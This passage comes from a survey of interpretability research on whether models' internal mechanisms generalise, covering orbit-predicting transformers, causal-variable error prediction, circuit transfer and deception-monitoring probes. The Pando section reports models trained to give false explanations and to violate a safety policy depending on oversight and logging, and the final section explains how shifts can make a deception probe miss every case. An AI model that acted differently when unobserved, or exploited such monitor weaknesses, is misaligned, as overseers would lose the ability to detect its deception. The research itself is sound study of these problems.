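Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its average squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

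They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small amount of new data) to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

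In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that the network's predictions followed. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple comparison method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, made predictions that led to Newton's law in all five samples.

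The comparison is not quite even, because the comparison method received the masses directly. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out.

They suspected that networks group states with the same legal next moves, like the middle lily pads. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct Othello boards, many reconstructions were wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves. But a network that groups states this way can still hold a map. The random-walk taxi network also represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes it less harmful for the network to confuse them.

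A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can damage a network's existing physical knowledge, and recommends reading that knowledge from the unchanged network with a linear probe. Fine-tuning is still a fair test for developers who plan to adapt a network to new tasks, but it provides weaker evidence of how the original network will respond to new inputs.

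### Ellipses or forces

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. But the network did not need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse that could be predicted from Kepler's geometry alone.

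*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the way the network received positions also handicapped it. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

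| Past positions available | Fit of a linear probe for force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two recent positions are enough to work out a planet's motion and apply Newton's law, while a long history makes it easy to fit an ellipse. The network given the long history made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the network with the lowest error on familiar orbits would therefore have favored the one that fits ellipses over the one that applies Newton's law.

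The difference would matter if a collision changed a planet's velocity. A network that applies Newton's law would need only two positions from after the collision, but a network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would be fitting mostly the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would generalize better to unfamiliar situations. Their evidence that it computes forces comes from probes, not from interventions or the fine-tuning test that the earlier network failed.

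### How much a partial model can predict

A network can be predictable, and useful on new tasks, without a complete world model. Vafa and colleagues took a transformer trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it to report which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without the earlier training. But when the two were fine-tuned on small random tasks, they were about equally good at giving the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board. The first network had evidently learned something about the board by predicting moves, but this stricter test did not detect it.

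Partial models work well as forecasts if people know where they stop working. For example, the random-walk network nearly always completes a valid ride when random turns replace up to half of its choices. This claim is modest, and it held up in a direct test. The claim that the network has a map of Manhattan sounds stronger and is largely true, but readers can't predict from it that the network will fail on a quarter of rides when the share of random turns rises to 75%.

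## Causal variables that predict a language model's mistakes

Beckmann and colleagues traced the random-walk taxi network's illegal moves to moments when its signal for the current intersection was weak. Measuring that signal during a ride might tell us whether the ride will fail, which we can't tell just from knowing that the network has a map. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried a similar check on a language model. They located internal variables that the model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then tested whether those variables still worked when the prompts changed. For most changes, this test separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did.

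The check takes place after the model has answered, so it doesn't predict answers to questions the model hasn't yet been asked. Two projects from 2026 attempt that harder task.

### Finding the variable behind a price check

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied how a language model called Alpaca answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $3 and $8? Item: $5." A natural algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. But the paper proposed four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone can't show which one a model uses.

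Interchange interventions swap activations between two questions. They can distinguish the candidates, but researchers first have to know which activations to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the activations, each of which may combine many neurons. According to the paper, earlier methods tried possible matches by brute force and assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons.

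Let Π be the matrix that projects an activation onto the learned directions. If h(base) and h(source) are a layer's activations on two questions, the swap produces

h(new) = h(base) − Π h(base) + Π h(source).

The swap replaces the base question's activation along the learned directions with the source question's, and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons and one learned direction, (0.6, 0.8). The base activation (1, 2) has a position of 2.2 along this direction, and the source activation (3, −1) has a position of 1. To match the source position, we move the base activation back by 1.2 along the direction, which gives (0.28, 1.04). Swapping this one variable therefore changes both neurons.

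Training adjusts the directions but not the model's weights. Each training example contains a base question, a source question and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. Suppose we want the directions for the lower-bound check, and the base question is the one about a $5 item between $3 and $8, where both checks are true.

| Source question | Lower-bound check | Upper-bound check | Answer to the source question | Base answer after swapping the lower-bound check |
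|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 item, between $6 and $9 | False | True | No | No |
| $6 item, between $1 and $4 | True | False | No | Yes |

Both source questions have the answer "no", but only the first should change the answer to the base question. Directions that carried the final answer would produce "no" both times, so training would move away from them.

Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 pairs of questions that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly. They found the lower-bound check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check around layers 11 and 12, both at the position of the item's price. If the price is below the lower bound, the model may answer no without checking the upper bound.

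Because the search uses only linear directions, it avoids the very flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues showed can match any network to any algorithm. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly for variables that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Transplanting a variable from a new question

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with familiar questions that the model is known to have answered correctly. For a new question, the researchers take the variable's value from the model's run on that question, insert it into runs on several of the familiar questions, and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

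Suppose the new question asks whether a £6 item costs between £4 and £9. Its lower-bound check should be true. We can take the lower-bound variable from the run on this question and insert it into the run on the verified question about the $4 item. That item fails only the lower-bound check for the range $6 to $9, so the answer should change from no to yes. If it usually does so across different verified questions, the model has probably compared the prices correctly despite the new currency. If it usually stays at no, we have reason to doubt the model's answer to the new question. We can then test the upper-bound check the same way.

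Repeating the test with different verified questions averages over everything else in the prompt, so a variable that works only with the details of one particular question gets a low score.

For tasks with a single important variable, we can use the model's own answer as the expected result. Suppose the model answers "Peru" when asked which country Lima is in. We copy the value of the country variable from that run into runs on prompts about other cities, and check whether the model now answers "Peru" for those cities.

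This check should detect a country that the model represents weakly, but not one that it represents clearly but wrongly. If the model had learned that Lima is in Chile, the transplant would produce "Chile" in every prompt, and the wrong answer would pass the check. The method's high scores on this task suggest that most of the mistakes in the test were not of this kind.

The second method, value probing, requires no transplants. It trains a linear classifier on verified questions to read the variable's value from the learned directions, for example whether the lower-bound check is true or false. On a new question, it uses the classifier's confidence as a sign that the model's answer is correct. A probability of 0.99 for "true" counts in favor of the answer, and 0.55 counts against it.

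Value probing takes less computation but was usually less accurate. This may be because a linear classifier can become more confident as activations move further from its decision boundary, even if they also move away from its training data.

### Ten changes to the prompts

The experiments covered five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways. Besides the price check, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter. In the last task, a user asks which book a passage comes from, and the correct response doesn't name it. The changes left each task the same but lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%.

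Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. They compared their methods with the probability the model gave to its own words, and with probes trained to recognize wrong answers from its activations.

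The table shows seven of the ten changes. For each change, the confidence column uses the best of four ways to calculate confidence. The probe reads the last position of the prompt.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name mentioned once, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
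| City's country, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City's country, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes. On the price check, the probe scored higher on the familiar questions, at 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. But when the currency symbol changed, the probe's score fell by about a third of a point, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only 0.05.

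A probe also scored 0.955 on familiar questions, but fell to 0.693 with the new currency, even though it read the price check's causal variables. The probe had learned which activations accompanied wrong answers in the old data, whereas counterfactual simulation tests the variables' effects. Counterfactual simulation also doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes.

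Another experiment varied the size of the shift. Each prompt contained two examples of cities from a single country, followed by a question about a city's country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed (90% to 89%), and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUC fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still had an AUC of 0.931.

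The method did worse than confidence when the Harry Potter passages grew from at most 64 words to 128. But the version of confidence that scored 0.931 on the longer passages scored 0.491 on the reworded requests, no better than guessing, so someone who had to choose one version before seeing the new prompts could not have relied on it.

Counterfactual simulation can compare either the first words of the outputs or the answers extracted from them. With the new currency, comparing first words scored only 0.624, about the same as confidence. Comparing extracted answers works better, but it requires a reliable way to recognize the answer, which is harder to provide for open-ended text.

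### The answer has to exist first

Counterfactual simulation runs the model once on the new question, then once on each verified question that receives the transplant. With 20 verified questions, this takes roughly 20 times as much computation as answering the question once. That may be worthwhile for reviewing medical records or deciding which answers a person should check, but the method can't establish before deployment how often the model will fail.

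The method also works best on the tasks where we need it least. Huang and colleagues know the algorithms for the price check and the repeated name, but anyone who knows those algorithms can also work out the correct answers. For exam questions, where a warning would be more useful, they know only how the model represents the position of its chosen option, not how it solves problems in algebra or law. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. With the distracting option, counterfactual simulation scored only 0.04 higher than confidence.

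A variable can have a strong causal effect on a model's output without being a useful predictor of its mistakes. Swapping some early-layer representations between inputs changed the output almost exactly as expected, but those representations were weak predictors of mistakes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price check, for instance, a model might read the price correctly and then compare it with the wrong bound.

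A transplant joins parts of two activations that might never occur together, so it may give later layers an unfamiliar input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this side effect. A transplant could therefore fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the model made a mistake.

### Choosing the shifts in advance

Another approach is to decide which shifts a description must survive, then measure its worst performance across all of them. Felekis and colleagues define the error of a causal abstraction in this way. For each environment ρ and intervention i, let D(ρ, i) be the mismatch between the detailed model and the simple one after the intervention. Then

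error = maximum over environments ρ of [average over interventions i of D(ρ, i)].

Suppose swaps give the wrong result 2% of the time with English names, 3% with French names and 25% with Chinese names. The average across the three environments is 10%, but the error by this definition is 25%.

Felekis and colleagues point out that learning an abstraction for every possible environment directly from data would require data from infinitely many environments. They limit the set of environments by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move the old values to produce the new ones. With a limit of 0.1 on their version of this distance, we could move every value by 0.1, or move 1% of the values by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

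Unlike the density-ratio bound, this approach can cover values that never appeared in the old data. But it averages over the inputs and interventions within each environment, so an abstraction with low error may still fail badly in rare cases.

The theory does not yet cover a language model answering questions about prices. It assumes that each variable equals a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and the method learns only linear maps between the two models. To apply it, someone would also have to express a change from English to Chinese names as a distance and choose a limit large enough to include it. Huang and colleagues' experiments measure performance under ten changes but give no bound for other changes.

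### Predicting decisions from ten examples

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability tools help people predict model decisions they have not yet seen. A tool can appear to help when asking the model would have worked just as well. To measure what the tools add beyond asking, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules and controlled what each model wrote about its rule.

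Each input describes a case with ten fields, and the model answers yes or no. The model's rule is a decision tree that depends on one to four of the fields. In one scenario, a model may decide whether to violate a safety policy based on the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their real rules, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their rules.

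The predictor is a pair of language models. It is given ten inputs with the hidden model's decisions and the output of one tool on those inputs. One language model writes a likely rule, and the other applies it to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
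|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and did harm when they weren't. Gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each field would affect the output, helped in all three cases, and relevance patching, a related method, helped more. The other internal tools did not reliably help.

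Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score every field, then measured how much of the variance in the scores different factors explained. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching scores, but only 2% in scores from the logit lens, which translates activations in middle layers into words. The field's identity explained 47% of the variance in logit lens scores. The logit lens therefore mostly revealed the content of the input rather than the information the model used to decide. Relevance patching's advantage here is similar to that of balanced truncation over variance-ranked modes.

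Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information that its output gives about the model's decision, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. Then

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

A tool that supplies I = 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and no internal tool can raise accuracy much.

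Even relevance patching left much of the behavior unpredictable. With rules that used four fields, it reached only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for the ten decisions alone. It was much better at identifying the fields than at finding the exact thresholds, such as the level of risk at which the decision changes. When explanations were false, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples reached 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. The program had an advantage, however, because it was designed to search for the right kind of rule.

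These are real forecasts, but they don't test prediction under distribution shift because the new inputs come from the same source as the ten examples. Distributed alignment search would be hard to use here because it starts from a proposed algorithm, and the predictor still has to find the rule.

### Whether a correct solution will survive

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants get a math problem and a model that solves it correctly, and have to predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. The name comes from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems that solve difficult math problems.

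The organizers reword problems, move them to new settings, rename variables, and add typing errors or irrelevant details. Mathematicians also make harder changes, including some that leave a problem with no solution, which the model should then report. The organizers write a program for each problem that computes the answer from quantities such as a triangle's side lengths, so they can generate versions with different numbers. In early tests, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on another problem fell from 100% to 10% when the problem was changed to have no solution.

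The organizers tested two simple methods for predicting robustness on one eight-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe on the last word or symbol of the problem reached 58%, with a reported uncertainty of 7.5 points, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%, with a reported uncertainty of 10 points.

Even the 58% may be too high, because it came from choosing the probe's best layer after seeing the results. When Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) chose the layer on separate data in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, the probe's accuracy was 55.2%. Its average accuracy across the model's layers was 50.1%.

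Ishraq and colleagues reported their entry's scores on the hidden validation cases before the final leaderboard, which the organizers scheduled for December 1, 2026. They had noticed that two models labeled on the same problem always received the same label, so they tried to predict robustness from the problem's difficulty. Their probes use a model's activations to estimate how long a reference model would reason about the problem, and the entry predicts that easier problems are robust.

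The entry was right on 10 of 14 cases with small models and 14 of 21 in the main contest. Always making the same prediction for each model would have been right on 9 and 12. On 34 published cases, the entry was right on 28 and this baseline on 18, but Ishraq and colleagues had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. They had also used test submissions to work out what share of each model's hidden cases were robust. Adjusting the activations along the probe's direction did not change how long a model reasoned, so there is no evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

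The relation reversed on a different collection of math problems. The probe's AUC fell from 0.88 on the competition problems to 0.35, so harder problems were more likely to count as robust. This is probably because "robust" meant something different in each collection. A model loses the label if any one type of change lowers its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. In the second collection, moving the problem to a new setting usually caused this drop. On the competition problems, the most common cause was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, although this is based on only seven problems.

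Ishraq and colleagues then gave the Skywork model problems with contradictory premises. It detected the contradiction in none of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Its reasoning about the original problem could be sound. To predict this failure, a description would have to include whether the model checks a problem's premises, which doesn't affect the answer when the premises are consistent.

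## Circuits tested on new versions of their task

Researchers choose which components to include in a circuit based on each component's effect on example prompts, so they may leave out one that matters only on other prompts, such as a component that checks a math problem's premises. In 2026, researchers transferred circuits between versions of the same task, and more than a third of the transfers failed.

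### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers look for a circuit by treating the network as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one is part of the input to the other. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

To score the circuit, they run the network but replace every signal from outside the circuit. The replacement may be zero, the signal's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, which is called resampling. They then measure how much of the behavior survives. Let m be the average amount by which the network's raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for a wrong one. A common measure is

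faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every signal has been replaced. A circuit that does as well as the whole network scores 1, and one that does no better than nothing scores 0. Scores above 1 and below 0 are also possible.

Automated methods for finding circuits estimate how much each edge affects the output on each prompt, average these estimates over the prompts, and keep the top-ranked edges. Averaging assumes the network handles every prompt the same way.

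### The indirect-object circuit

Early circuits took a lot of manual work to find. The best known is from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom reached the park, Tom handed a ball to". The model nearly always prefers "Ann". A simple algorithm could get this answer by listing the names, removing any that appear twice, and outputting the one left.

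Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that affected it and then the heads that affected those, 26 in all. Some detect that the second "Tom" repeats an earlier name. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "Tom". The name movers then copy "Ann" to the output. When the researchers replaced everything else with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

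However, when the researchers removed all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job had taken over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested whether it was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The two usually behaved alike, but when the researchers searched for exceptions, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's preference differ from the model's by almost as much as the model's entire original preference. The model therefore had further ways to do the task that the circuit lacked.

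Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If another sentence repeats "Ann" as well, removing repeated names leaves no answer. On such passages, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. An extra mention of "Tom" did not cause this problem. The prediction held on a new kind of input, although the researchers admit that someone could have found these passages without the circuit. It was also incomplete, because the algorithm does not explain why the model was still right 77% of the time.

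### Moving a circuit to another version

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer more systematically. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: choosing the indirect object, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. One version of the indirect-object task replaces names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They used GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

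For each version, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, using 600 prompts, and scored it on 200 others. They then tried it on a second version and compared it with that version's own circuit:

shortfall = score of the version's own circuit − score of the transferred circuit.

Some shortfall could arise by chance because the test has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of random samples from each version's test prompts, allowing repeats within a sample, and scored that version's own circuit on both samples. The version's noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 points on a scale where 100 matches the whole model, and individual floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. A transfer counts as a failure if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' floors.

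| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 100 of the 272 transfers failed. Transfers between names and "Person X" failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 56 on the lettered sentences, compared with 83 for the circuit for letters. On names, the circuit for letters scored 60, compared with 73 for the circuit for names.

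A circuit can fail on a new version of a task even when the full model handles that version correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered every test prompt correctly in all versions of the indirect-object task, yet its circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction for six of its seven pairs. Judging the model by a transferred circuit would have underestimated how well it generalized, as with the four-dimensional attention heads in the bracket networks.

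The noise floor also leaves out variation from the choice of discovery prompts, because it varies only the test prompts and keeps the circuit fixed. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same version's data, only 58% of the edges in either circuit were in both. A version's own circuit is also not always the best one for it. On a set of GPT-2 sentences with the names in mixed order, the set's own circuit scored 0.73, but a circuit found only on sentences that mention the giver first scored 0.85. These problems are unlikely to account for large shortfalls, but one of the seven two-way failures depends on a shortfall of 5.9 points, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

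### Letting the data vote

A circuit may depend on the particular examples used to find it. To identify components that remain in the circuit when those examples change, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an ordinary discovery method 1,000 times, deleting each example with a fixed probability p before each run. A component enters the certified circuit if the runs show with high confidence that its true rate of inclusion is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. They certify a component as outside the circuit if its rate of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise, the method abstains, and the component is left out of the circuit without a guarantee.

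A short argument explains what this guarantees. Suppose somebody changes r of the examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of the changed examples, and its result is then the same as before. The change can therefore move a component's rate by at most 1 − pʳ, so a component that starts above τ keeps a majority of the votes if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or equivalently pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The condition holds for r = 1, since 0.6 is above 0.55, but not for r = 2, since 0.36 is below 0.55. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of the 50 images that define a class. For language tasks, they extended the guarantee to 59 changes by setting p to 0.99, but each run then used an average of only one of the 100 prompts.

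Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same, but they prove this only for the majority vote. After one image changes, a component's rate could fall from 96% to 56%, and the 95% rule would then exclude it. The guarantee also covers only which components belong to the circuit and does not limit the circuit's errors when the test images change.

They therefore measured separately how well the circuits do on other images. They found circuits for 100 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs in ResNet-101, an image classifier, then tested them on four shifted collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best circuit size for each collection.

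| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| Blurred | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| Unusual settings, poses or weather | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Chosen because they fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| Objects outside the usual categories | 81 | 93 | 98 |

The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones and more accurate on every collection, but they described the network poorly. On the images chosen to fool classifiers, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

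Anani and colleagues also repeated circuit discovery on each shifted collection and compared the new circuits with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped with their originals more than ordinary circuits did, except on the collection of objects outside the usual categories, where the overlap varied widely between classes for both methods. This comparison is better evidence of stability than the accuracy scores, because a circuit can't get a high overlap just by favoring one answer.

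### Replacing components is also a shift

All of these scores depend on replacing signals. Like transplanting a variable between prompts, this can give the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a neuron in the circuit outputs max(0, p + q), where p comes from inside the circuit and q from outside. On one prompt p = 4 and q = −3, and on another p = 6 and q = −5, so the neuron outputs 1 on both. The table shows what happens when we replace q.

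| Value used for q | Output when p = 4 | Output when p = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 4 | 6 |
| Average, −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Value from the other prompt | 0 | 3 |

Even the last replacement, which uses real values of q, pairs them with values of p that never occur with them, so the neuron receives unfamiliar inputs even on familiar prompts. A circuit can therefore score badly because the replacements disrupt its components, or score well because they happen not to.

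Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this kind of score ranks the worse of two equal-sized circuits as better. For most tasks, the worse circuit is the one that matches the intact model's answers, including its mistakes, on fewer new prompts. The faithfulness score instead compares all the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the score ranked the worse circuit as better, for circuits found by four automated methods.

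| Models | Value from another prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language models | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Small models with known mechanisms | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |

For pretrained models, scores based on zeros were not much better than chance, since tossing a coin would pick the worse circuit at most half the time. The comparison is probably biased toward resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was worse. When scores based on resampling picked the worse circuit, it matched the pretrained model's behavior one or two percentage points less often than the better circuit, on average, for each discovery method. With zeros, the average gap for one method was almost 12 points.

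The researchers then took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the wrong rankings. However, the search tried up to 50 sets per pair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

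### What a failed transfer shows

A circuit may fail on a new version of its task because the discovery method picked the wrong components, because the circuit covers only part of the task, or because the network uses different parts on different inputs. The replacements for components outside the circuit can also cause a failure, since the circuit may work with them on one version of the task but not on another.

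A circuit may fail on a new version of its task because the discovery method picked the wrong components. If so, a second circuit, found on fresh prompts from the original version, might transfer. Repeating the discovery is therefore a sensible check before drawing conclusions about the network.

If a circuit fails on a second version of a task, but the second version's circuit works on the first, the first circuit may cover only part of what the second does. In one set of tests, the prompt put objects in eight boxes and asked about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. But the circuit for the last box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit. The last-box circuit may contain everything needed for the first box, but the two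 circuits might also be different mechanisms that share some components.

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that the network uses different mechanisms. Comparing the circuits' edges is not enough to show this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, but the words were common in some sequences and rare in others. The circuits had different edges, and those for rarer words were larger, yet they transferred broadly. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Extracting circuits again with words of the same frequency also gave different edges, so many of the differences came from the method rather than the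 network.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorized pairing, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The result also depends on strict scoring, which keeps only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. This looser scoring raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid how the circuits differed.

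Successful transfer does not show that there is only one mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and found a single circuit for both in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The joint circuit mostly combined edges from both. With another discovery method, the joint circuit worked only on addition, so mixing tasks does not always produce a circuit that works on both.

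To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which edges matter on each one, then find a separate circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of versions that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two versions without using labels for where each prompt came from. For the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than dividing the prompts at random. Predicting behavior on a new prompt also requires knowing which circuit applies to it, a problem they leave open.

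## Probes that watch for deception and harmful requests

Someone monitoring a deployed model may only need a warning when the model deceives a user or when a user asks for help with something harmful, without knowing which circuit handles the prompt. A probe is the coarsest description that could provide this warning, because it reduces a layer's thousands of activations to a single score. Researchers can train one on a few hundred labeled examples, and running it adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

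Probes have kept anywhere from nearly all to almost none of their accuracy under distribution shift. In the examples from earlier sections, ordinary probes recognized harmful requests in new jailbreaks better than probes built on dictionary features, but a probe for wrong answers failed when a currency symbol changed.

### From activations to an alarm

To train a linear probe, researchers record a layer's activations x on labeled examples and fit a list of weights w and an offset b. The score is

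score = w · x + b,

often averaged over the tokens of a prompt or an answer. Logistic regression, the usual method, looks for weights that give deceptive examples high scores and honest ones low scores, with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method uses the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones as w. In either case, the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

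The score depends only on an activation's position along the direction w. After a shift, w may no longer be the direction that best separates deceptive answers from honest ones, but it can still rank the deceptive ones higher. Even if the ranking holds, the original threshold can fail. Suppose honest answers score about −2 and deceptive ones about 2 on familiar inputs, so a threshold of 0 separates them. If every score is 5 points lower on new inputs, deceptive answers still score higher than honest ones, but the monitor flags none of them.

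Most studies of probes report the AUC, which measures only how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. In this example it would be a perfect 1 before and after the shift. To find out whether a monitor would work, we also need to know how many cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises at a threshold chosen in advance.

### A feature that accompanies deception

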